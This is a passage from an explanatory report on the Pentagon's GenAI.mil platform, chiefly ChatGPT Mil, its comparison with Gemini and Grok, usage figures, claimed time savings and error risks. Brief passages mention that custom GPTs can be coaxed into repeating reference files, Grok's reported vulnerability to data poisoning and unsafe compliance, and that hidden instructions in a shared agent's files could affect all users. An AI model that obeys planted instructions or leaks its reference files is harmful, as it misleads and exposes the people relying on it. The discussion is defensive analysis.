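3. The software finds passages in the rules that seem relevant. It gives them to the model along with the clerk's instructions, the receipt and the captain's message.
4. The model asks for anything missing, then drafts an entry for each line of the form.
5. The captain checks the draft, copies it into the official travel system and signs the claim.

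Suppose the hotel cost $140 a night for three nights, but the rules cap reimbursement at $130 a night. They also allow $68 a day for meals, reduced to 75 percent on the first and last days. The captain should claim $390 for the hotel and $238 for four days of meals, a total of $628. If the model leaves out the reduction, it will enter $272 for meals and the claim will be $34 too high, though the draft will look just as neat.

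The captain therefore has to check the dates and amounts against the receipt and open the rules that the model cites, because a real citation can still fail to support the figure next to it. The clerk has to replace the reference files whenever the rules change. One outdated file could put the same mistake into hundreds of claims, whereas people who fill in forms by hand make different mistakes.

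The receipt and the conversation should stay in the government environment. OpenAI promised in February to isolate this data and not to use it to train its public or commercial models. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a broader promise, that ChatGPT Mil would not use the data to train its models at all, but it is safer to rely on OpenAI's own wording.

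ChatGPT Mil is isolated from the outside world, but colleagues who use a custom GPT can often get it to repeat text from its reference files, so the clerk shouldn't upload someone's old claim as an example.

The travel claim in this example would usually contain a name, a home address and bank details, but Navy guidance still barred personally identifiable information from GenAI.mil when ChatGPT Mil launched. A Navy captain would therefore have had to remove the name from the receipt, use the GPT only for the rules and the arithmetic, and type the personal details into the official system. The GPT would be more useful under the looser rules that Marines now have.

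### The uses officials proposed

An OpenAI official suggested several uses to Nextgov before the launch. Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, might use ChatGPT Mil to plan, allocate resources or coordinate disaster response with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Joint Staff's logistics directorate might use it to simplify paperwork. Logisticians at the combatant commands "would be a natural audience", the official said, and could use it to draft transportation requirements or reconcile supply and maintenance updates.

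A language model can, for example, help reconcile updates. A supply report might list twelve trucks as available while a maintenance log describes three of them as waiting for parts. A spreadsheet formula could miss the conflict if the two documents identify the trucks differently. A model can often match the records and flag the discrepancy, but somebody still has to check how many trucks run.

Disaster response is harder because deciding which town gets water and generators first depends on facts that change by the hour. A tool that relies on uploaded files and a stored search collection could easily have outdated information. It would probably be more useful for routine paperwork, such as drafting the request for supplies, than for deciding where to send them.

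A person familiar with uses at OpenAI told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of military work is unclassified and that much of it is routine document work in human resources, logistics and contracting. All of these uses were suggestions from the seller, not reports of what staff had done with the product.

### Whether combat is off limits

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Nextgov in background interviews that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. This is best read as an intention, because no published contract term makes it binding. The Pentagon insists on "all lawful uses" in its AI contracts, and much combat is lawful. OpenAI's red lines also allow for combat, since they concern autonomous weapons, not fighting in general.

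OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT isn't a good fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power. This reason is convincing for a patrol that has lost its radio link, but much less so for a headquarters with reliable connections, where officers do much of the planning for combat.

The rule against classified information is probably a stronger barrier. Target lists and war plans are usually classified, so an officer who wanted help with an air strike could not use ChatGPT Mil without breaking the rule. But OpenAI has separately agreed to supply its models for classified networks, and the Pentagon told Nextgov that it is testing other tools for combat. OpenAI's technology could therefore still support combat outside ChatGPT Mil.

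The boundary is hard to draw in logistics. A clerk who uses ChatGPT Mil to schedule fuel deliveries is doing office work, even if the fuel goes to bombers. The officials presumably meant something narrower, such as choosing targets or directing troops.

The Pentagon's public language is also more warlike than the background interviews. Its release on ChatGPT Mil refers to "warfighter mission sets and decision superiority". When Hegseth announced in January that Grok would join the platform, he criticized AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The department could change its position on combat use of GenAI.mil, and nothing OpenAI has published would clearly let the company object.

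### How it compares with Gemini and Grok

Grok for Government, branded Starshield AI, arrived on GenAI.mil the same day as ChatGPT Mil. It comes from the company Elon Musk formed in 2026 by merging xAI with SpaceX. All three products on the platform have the same security rating.

| | Gemini for Government | ChatGPT Mil | Grok for Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On GenAI.mil since** | 9 December 2025 | 31 August 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
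| **Approval** | CUI at Impact Level 5 | CUI at Impact Level 5 | CUI at Impact Level 5 |
| **Model** | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash added in April 2026 | Probably GPT-5.4 at launch; GPT-5.6 Terra promised | Version not stated at launch |
| **Functions officials emphasized** | Chat, answers drawn from uploaded documents, Google Search | Chat, files, projects, custom GPTs, Offline Search | Reasoning modes, workspaces, projects, playbooks |

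The Department of War's release on Grok lists three reasoning modes, called Auto, Fast and Expert. The names suggest that users can choose a quick answer or a slower, more careful one, or let the software decide. Grok's reusable "playbooks" are supposed to "capture and scale institutional knowledge". They sound much like custom GPTs, since both let the whole office use one employee's method.

Edwards reported that staff had already built more than 100,000 custom AI agents on GenAI.mil by early July, when Gemini was the only commercial model there. The three products seem to overlap heavily, and the clearest difference is in how they look things up. A defense official told Nextgov that they liked Gemini for searching and for collecting material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for "more, like, text-based work". That is one person's preference, and the Pentagon has not published a test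 of the three products on the same military tasks.

### Why the Pentagon wants several suppliers

The same official said the Pentagon offers several models so that people can choose the one they prefer for each task. The main strategic reason is to avoid "vendor lock", in which a customer depends so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes too expensive. A War Department official told Vincent that the department would keep building a system that prevents this.

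Having several suppliers also protects the Pentagon if it falls out with one of them. SecureWorld (2026) made this argument in an article on the launch, citing the dispute that had kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform. The argument is strong because if Google raised its prices or withdrew, staff could continue drafting in ChatGPT Mil the same day.

But the Pentagon went too far when it claimed that adding Grok was "eliminating vendor lock". An office that spends a year building custom GPTs and filling projects with files can't necessarily move them to Gemini or turn them into Grok playbooks. Air Force staff similarly lost their chat histories when their old chatbot, NIPRGPT, closed. To reduce this dependence, the Pentagon would need a way to export instructions, files and conversations in a form another product can read. It hasn't announced one for GenAI.mil.

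The Air Force Personnel Center's article gives another reason, which is that users can now get "a first, second and third opinion". This can help. If two models were each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only 1 percent of the time. In practice their mistakes are often related, because the companies train them on much of the same public text. Disagreement between two models is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer than the 1 percent figure suggests. For the captain's travel claim, reading the rule is quicker and more reliable than asking two more chatbots.

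### The objections to Grok

Grok was by far the most controversial of the three. In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said it would go live on GenAI.mil "later this month", but it took more than seven months.

The speech came days after Grok had drawn international criticism for producing sexualized deepfakes of real people without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it, and Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation (Michigan Public, *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry*, 2026). In February, six Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth about the plans (Clifford, *Grok Bot Usage By Defense Department Queried By Senate Democrats*, 2026). They also objected to Grok's reported promotion of Holocaust denial and racist ideas (JNS, *Senate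 Democrats press Pentagon on reported plans to use Grok AI*).

Government staff had their own concerns, which are more relevant to military use. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported several of them from unnamed sources:

- A team at the General Services Administration (GSA) found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". In other words, without added safeguards Grok was too willing to do what users asked.
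- The National Security Agency concluded in a classified review in November 2024 that Grok had security problems that other models, including Claude, did not. This deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using it.
- During the Biden administration, the CDAO declined to use Grok at all. Its concerns included weak safeguards, training data that was hard to trace and too little testing by xAI of its own defenses.
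- People who had reviewed Grok for government use said it was unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which false or manipulated material corrupts the data that a model relies on.

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, left in February 2026. The Journal's sources said that his team had circulated memos about Grok's problems and that he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. Johnson did not confirm this when the newspaper asked, and pointed to a farewell post praising his staff.

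Senator Elizabeth Warren raised these reports in a March letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The letter was about classified systems, but some of its questions apply equally to GenAI.mil. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had tested Grok as it tests other purchases, and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems that the two agencies found. She also noted that hundreds of thousands of private Grok conversations had appeared in Google's search results in 2025. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked the government to bar Grok from federal use, according to its *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*.

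xAI has answered some of the criticism. It apologized after Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", and blamed a code update, FedScoop reported. It told members of Congress that it regards harmful biases as "failures to be eradicated", according to Jewish Insider. After the deepfake scandal, it limited image generation and editing to paying customers. That is a weak remedy, since people who pay can misuse the tools too.

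In response, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell told The Wall Street Journal that the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. Gruenbaum, a GSA official, said the agency rigorously evaluates all frontier models, including xAI's. Neither statement addressed the findings. The Department of War's launch release in August didn't mention them, and xAI and SpaceX did not respond when Vincent asked for comment that day.

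But US officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games, the Journal reported. This strength may come from the same weakness, since a model that rarely declines a request will also play an enemy convincingly.

Some of the objections matter less on GenAI.mil than they did for the public version. The separate government environment should keep private conversations out of Google search results, and the launch release lists no image tools. The National Security Agency's review was nearly two years old by August, and xAI had released newer models since then.

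Bias and data poisoning are harder to dismiss, because a model trained on corrupted data will still have the problem inside the secure environment. The Pentagon suggests that purchasing staff use Grok for market research. An officer who used it to compare rocket companies would be relying on a model whose maker sells rocket launches to the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that Grok favors SpaceX, but the officer would be wise to use another model or, better, to read the companies' own documents. The Pentagon could answer much of the criticism by publishing how the government version performed in testing and which safeguards it added.

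## How much GenAI.mil is used, and what is known of its benefits and errors

At a conference on 22 September 2026, James Mazol, the Pentagon's deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, estimated that about 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about 500,000 of them were using it nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026).

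These figures cover the whole platform. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have published a figure for ChatGPT Mil alone, and the totals give little indication of how many people use it. GenAI.mil had already reached 1.7 million users in early July, when it offered only Gemini, and Mazol gave the same total three weeks after ChatGPT Mil launched. Either 50,000 or several hundred thousand regular ChatGPT Mil users would be consistent with what officials have said. Officials do not seem to have released a newer total between October and early December.

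### Counting users

Most of the official figures count everyone who has used the platform at least once, so the September 2026 total includes anyone who tried Gemini in December 2025 and never went back. In February a Pentagon official counted 1.1 million "unique users". In April Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the research and engineering office, counted 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). The Pentagon raised the figure to 1.3 million on 1 May, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*.

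Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, caused some confusion in June by telling the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*). Constantin (2026) therefore reported 1.5 million "daily users" in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Defense One's *Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, a page sponsored by Google, puts the number of daily users at 1.7 million.

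Michael's number was almost certainly the running total, because it falls between May's 1.3 million and the 1.6 million people who the CDAO said in late June "have used" the platform. Mazol's estimate of near-daily use, three months later, was a third as large.

In late September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the highest figure, which came from Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO.

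| Date | Number | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GenAI.mil | 80,000 | Michael and Mazol | Pentagon staff using generative AI |
| Early February 2026 | 1.1 million | Pentagon official, in DefenseScoop | "Unique users" to date |
| April | Over 1.2 million | Glassman, in DefenseScoop | "Discrete users" |
| 1 May | 1.3 million | Pentagon announcement, in SOAA | Users, apparently to date |
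| June | 1.5 million | Michael, in DefenseScoop | Described as daily users; probably users to date |
| Late June | Over 1.6 million | CDAO, in a Department of War release | People who "have used" it |
| Early July | About 1.7 million | Kelley and Edwards | Users, apparently to date |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Mazol, in Harper | People who have used it |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | Mazol, in Harper | People using generative AI "pretty much every day" |
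| Late September | Over 2 million | Stanley, in Graham | Described as users in one week |

Mazol's total of 1.7 million users and Stanley's 2 million weekly users can't both be right if they count people in the same way, because weekly users can't exceed the total. Mazol may have been repeating the July total. The platform gained about 120,000 users a month between February and July, and at that rate it would have reached 2 million by late September.

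But even then, nearly everyone who had ever tried GenAI.mil would have had to use it in the same week. The 2 million seems more likely to be a new running total, or a count of visits rather than people. Until the Pentagon explains the number, Mazol's estimate is the safer guide to regular use.

### A check on daily use

The number of prompts (messages users send to the chatbot) gives a rough check on these claims. In May, the research and engineering office reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026).

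*57 million prompts ÷ 1.3 million users ≈ 44 prompts per user*

That is an average of 44 prompts per person in a little over five months, or about two a week. Many people joined partway through, so the weekly average for the time they were on the platform would be somewhat higher, but most users still can't have used it daily. If one million people had sent one prompt every working day from 9 February to 22 May, they alone would have sent about 74 million.

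The total number of prompts limits how many heavy users there could have been, even if a small group sent most of them. Half a million people sending one prompt each working day since the launch would have sent about 57 million, the entire total. Someone who relies on a chatbot probably sends several prompts a day, so there were probably far fewer than 500,000 near-daily users in the spring. Use may have grown a lot by September. Mazol's number may also be too high, since he offered it as an impression ("I would say") and did not define a power user.

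### The starting figure of 80,000

Michael compared the 1.5 million users with "just 80,000" in December 2025. Rogelberg (2026) expresses this increase as a percentage in the title of *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*.

The 80,000 figure is hard to believe. NIPRGPT alone had drawn about 700,000 users by the time it closed that month. Mazol also gave 80,000, but for the start of Trump's second term in January 2025, and he included staff who used the military's homemade models. NIPRGPT had 80,000 users after its first three months in 2024, so officials may have been repeating an old count, although nobody has confirmed this. An increase from 700,000 to 1.5 million is about 114 percent.

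GenAI.mil grew faster than its predecessor, NIPRGPT. It passed one million users in two months, whereas NIPRGPT took about a year and a half to reach 700,000. But senior leaders ordered staff to use GenAI.mil, and Glassman told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into it. The user totals therefore partly reflect how well staff followed orders.

Officials also disagree about the size of the workforce. Mazol's figure of 1.7 million users is 57 percent of his workforce total of 3 million, but 49 percent of Michael's 3.5 million. Glassman pointed out that the department employs many mechanics and other people who don't spend the day at a computer, and said he cared more about efficiency than about the share of staff using the tool.

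### Agents built on the platform

MeriTalk reported that in March 2026 the Pentagon released a tool that lets staff build custom AI assistants, which it calls agents, without writing code. In April, Glassman said that staff had built 100,000 of them within two weeks of the CDAO starting to release agents.

Three weeks later, Stanley gave Congress a lower number, writing in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the platform had "deployed over 60,000 AI agents". In June, the CDAO wrote that staff had deployed "hundreds of thousands". Glassman may have counted every agent created, and Stanley only those put into use. That would explain the drop between April and May, but the number in use would then have had to at least triple in about six weeks to reach the June figure.

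None of these counts shows how many agents people still use. An office might rely on one good agent every day, while an employee elsewhere makes ten in an afternoon and forgets them. It would be more useful to know how many agents someone other than their creator had used in the past month, and how many had been corrected.

Stanley's two examples were agents that search federal laws in the US Code and agents that give guidance on the law of armed conflict. Both mainly find and explain rules, so they appear closer to custom GPTs than to software that carries out a task by itself. The CDAO also has a task force that helps units, including the 82nd Airborne Division, fit AI into their work, according to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*.

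### The claimed time savings

Michael told the Hudson Institute that staff could use the platform to draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He did not name a report, and he gave the figures while speaking as an imaginary employee who had just discovered the tool. The claim is anecdotal at best, though he may have had a real case in mind.

Nobody has published who timed the work or whether the five hours included checking the draft and getting it approved. It is also unclear whether anyone compared the draft's accuracy with that of earlier reports. The Pentagon did not respond when Rogelberg asked for comment.

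The benefit could be real even if Michael exaggerated it. If the software drafted the report in five hours and staff then spent 60 hours checking each figure against the original records, the office would still save 135 hours. Skipping the checks would save 195 hours, but the office might then send Congress a false number.

Saving this much time on every report to Congress would be worthwhile, but the total would be small for a workforce of 3 million. The Pentagon owed Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. If each report took 5 hours instead of 200, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours, or about 130 people working full time for a year.

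Glassman told a similar story at the April conference. A short-staffed team had to produce a report for Congress, and he told them to use GenAI.mil. About a week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years". He didn't identify the report. Its readers in Congress would have been better judges than the team, who were assessing their own work and speaking to the official who had told them to use the tool.

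Accuracy matters more in these reports than in most office writing. Congress uses them to hold the military accountable for its spending, and errors could undermine that, as *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* points out. A language model can easily make a weak report read better, so readers might find it more convincing without having more reason to trust its figures.

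The CDAO has made a stronger claim than either official, writing that staff are "cutting many tasks from months to days". The Department of War release containing this claim gives no measurements to support it.

Glassman doubts that there will be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, and compares the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He is right about the department as a whole, where too many other things change at once. But the Pentagon could easily test GenAI.mil on a single task. It could choose 40 routine reports from the more than a thousand due, assign half at random to teams using GenAI.mil, record all the hours spent, and have reviewers count the errors without knowing which teams had used AI.

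Army doctrine writers have been more modest about AI's benefits. Creed, who set the guidance for their use of AI, told them to treat it as a tool, "not a panacea". According to MilitarySpot, the changes so far have been small, and Creed expects even "shaving at the margins" to eventually get doctrine to soldiers sooner.

Rogelberg reports that AI saves some civilian workers up to an hour a day, but that analysts have found little or no increase in overall productivity, which they attribute to too few people using it. In an April survey by the software company WalkMe, more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools to do a job by hand.

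GenAI.mil probably saves time on first drafts. There is no good evidence yet that it saves as much as Michael claims, or of how much of the saved time staff must then spend on checking.

### What staff have said

The fullest account of staff opinion is DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, published just over a week after the platform opened. Most of the people interviewed were anonymous, and they were describing an early version that offered only Gemini, so their complaints about missing features may be out of date.

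One of the most satisfied users, an infantry corporal, outlined standard operating procedures for his company, told the model what he wanted them to achieve, and found that it covered points he hadn't considered. He still proofread and fact-checked the result. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the military had given its staff, if not the best.

A reservist who used GenAI.mil for 60-day training plans found them acceptable, but they lacked the military's doctrinal terms and included some generic filler. He still expected the platform to save time eventually.

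A defense official familiar with the military's earlier chatbots said others were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which was about to close. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use GenAI.mil until someone explained which tasks it was for. Several people wanted to know who could read their prompts and whether the companies would train on them. OpenAI's February promises partly address the question about training for ChatGPT Mil.

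Some early uses of GenAI.mil may have broken the rules. Staff mentioned using it for awards packages and performance reviews, and some of them probably did not remove the personal data first.

A later hands-on review, DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, found that the platform had improved and processed data securely, but that users often needed "clunky workarounds" that slowed them down. The Pentagon has not published staff reactions to ChatGPT Mil or a survey of the platform's users, which would be a better guide than a dozen interviews.

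### Audits and independent studies

No auditor, inspector general or academic group appears to have published an evaluation of GenAI.mil's results. Less information is public than at civilian agencies because the Pentagon is exempt from filing the inventories of AI use required of other federal agencies, as GAO notes in a report on generative AI. In February, DefenseScoop described the department as not forthcoming about how the platform was actually being used.

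The existing reviews cover related matters:

- **AI governance.** An evaluation released in November 2024 found that the CDAO was behind schedule on some of its governance work, according to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s* (2024). On 29 June 2026 the inspector general announced a check on the recommendations still open from that evaluation and four others, in the Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). This could lead to better rules for GenAI.mil, but the memo doesn't mention the platform.
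- **Purchasing.** GAO examined 13 purchases of AI at the Pentagon and three other agencies. It recommended that they systematically collect the lessons learned from such purchases, and all four agreed.
- **Congress.** A House subcommittee received Stanley's written statement in May. It contains numbers of users, agents and people trained, but none for errors or hours saved.

The closest thing to an independent test was a weeklong exercise in May 2025, in which war gamers at the Army War College used a different product, Scale AI's generative AI system Donovan. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025) report in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* that when users asked how long a unit would take to move, Donovan guessed from its data instead of calculating an answer. It also reasoned poorly about geography and retained little of its earlier work unless users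 managed this for it.

ChatGPT Mil wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way, because the test is more than a year old and newer models are much better at arithmetic, especially if they can run a calculation in code. The testers' method is still useful. They gave the system a realistic task whose answer they could check, and the published figures for GenAI.mil include no results from tests of that kind.

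Wilcox and Pfaff also found that reporting the faults did not get them fixed, because the program that paid for Donovan's licenses could not pay for further development. OpenAI's prototype agreement, which includes testing and refining models, might avoid this problem if it covers ChatGPT Mil.

### Errors in office work

A chatbot can state something false as confidently as something true, and such an error is more serious in a safety document than in an email. Staff asked DefenseScoop whether they should use AI for the risk worksheets that units fill in before rifle range training, or for weather analysis before a drone flight. A worksheet that leaves out a hazard may look complete, and the officer who signs it may not notice.

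Source material can introduce errors even when the model reads it correctly. In December 2025 the defense official who had criticized GenAI.mil's features said that Gemini there drew on stored web pages by default, and that few users would know they could turn this off. The official called the default "catastrophic for accuracy", which seems too strong, since a current official web page is often a better source than a model's training data. But an officer who needs the exact wording of a regulation should use the regulation itself.

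People may also stop checking AI output. In a civilian case, the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's former cost-cutting project, used ChatGPT to flag federal funding for diversity programs and canceled a museum's $350,000 grant for a new heating and air-conditioning system, according to court documents that Rogelberg describes. Anyone who read the grant's purpose with any care should have questioned that decision. This was not ChatGPT Mil, but Pentagon staff who sort contracts or budget lines could make the same kind of mistake.

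Over-reliance on AI can do harm even when the text contains no factual errors. Small Wars Journal reports that military leaders use ChatGPT and similar tools for evaluations, awards and counseling statements, and argues that AI can't replace leadership. Evaluations help decide who is promoted. If a captain enters three facts about each of ten sergeants and accepts the polished paragraphs the model returns, the evaluations may reflect the model's style more than the sergeants themselves. Some staff also worried that junior troops would never learn to write these documents.

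A mistake in a shared agent can be much more serious than a wrong travel claim. For example, an agent that answers questions on the law of armed conflict might say that a hospital can lose its protection if enemy forces fight from it, but leave out that attackers must generally give a warning first. Everyone who asked would get the same dangerous answer, and they might trust the agent more than an ordinary chatbot because a military office built it.

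A shared agent also makes prompt injection more dangerous. A document with hidden instructions in the agent's reference files could affect every user until someone removes it.

Most agents on GenAI.mil seem to give advice that a person still has to act on. Agents that could act by themselves would be riskier, as the attack on Hugging Face suggests. In September, Stanley said the department was reconsidering how to integrate agents and map their workflows. This would be a good time to decide which actions always need a person's approval and to record what each agent does.

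### Training and review

The main safeguard is still the user's own checking, which works only if people have the time and knowledge to find the mistakes.

Training has lagged well behind access. Staff told DefenseScoop that there was no formal training at the launch. Stanley said that more than 30,000 people had received some training by May 2026, about 2.5 percent of the 1.2 million users he reported. In June, Michael said that 50,000 had signed up and that there was still a waiting list. Even if all of them had finished, they would be only about 3 percent of users. Some people will have learned from their own service or at home, but the waiting list suggests that many want more training than they are getting.

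Michael played down the danger, telling the Hudson Institute that the platform had clear policies and guardrails and comparing it to a web browser, which staff could also misuse. That comparison covers deliberate misuse but not false answers to legitimate questions, which are the more common problem in office work.

National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026) describes the immediate challenge as teaching troops to use this technology while people are still learning its capabilities and risks. A short course could start by having trainees look for a wrong date or an invented regulation in a convincing draft, which would probably help more than another reminder to check everything.

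Telling readers when AI helped write a document would also be useful. Wilcox and Pfaff disclose that they used Gemini, through GenAI.mil, to write the abstract of their commentary and that one of them lightly edited it. With a similar note on a report to Congress, readers would know which parts to check most carefully, and the Pentagon could compare errors in reports written with and without AI.

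### The shortage of computing capacity

Greater use of GenAI.mil requires more computing power, because a model has to process every prompt. At the September conference where Mazol gave his figures, Stanley said that putting AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". He added, "We don't have the capacity," and called this an industry-wide problem.

Stanley wants the department to choose models of the right size for each task. A small model can shorten an email using much less computing power than a large one, which leaves more for difficult analysis. This could also save money, though a smaller model may cost more per completed task if it fails more often. The proposal is in tension with the campaign to get everyone using AI every day, because leaders who praise rising user numbers give staff no reason to ask whether a task needs AI at all.

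The Pentagon's longer-term answer is a program called AI Arsenal. Michael said in June that the department needed more capacity to expand its uses of AI, and it has requested close to $30 billion for the program in fiscal 2027. Stanley's statement to Congress describes three kinds of site:

- national centers of 100 megawatts or more, which would train the largest models on classified data
- regional centers of 10 megawatts or more, which would adapt models for combatant commands and intelligence agencies
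- portable units of up to 1 megawatt, which could work near the fighting without a connection

Much of this is for classified and battlefield work, so it may do little to shorten a clerk's wait for an answer from ChatGPT Mil. Michael said that secret and top-secret work needs specialized clouds cut off from other systems, and the frontier models planned for those networks will add to the demand.

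New data centers also take years to build, and Michael worries that local opposition will slow them down. Stanley told Congress that the department would use industry's existing capacity in the meantime. The Pentagon will therefore probably keep competing with the companies' other customers for computing power while it urges more of its staff to use GenAI.mil.
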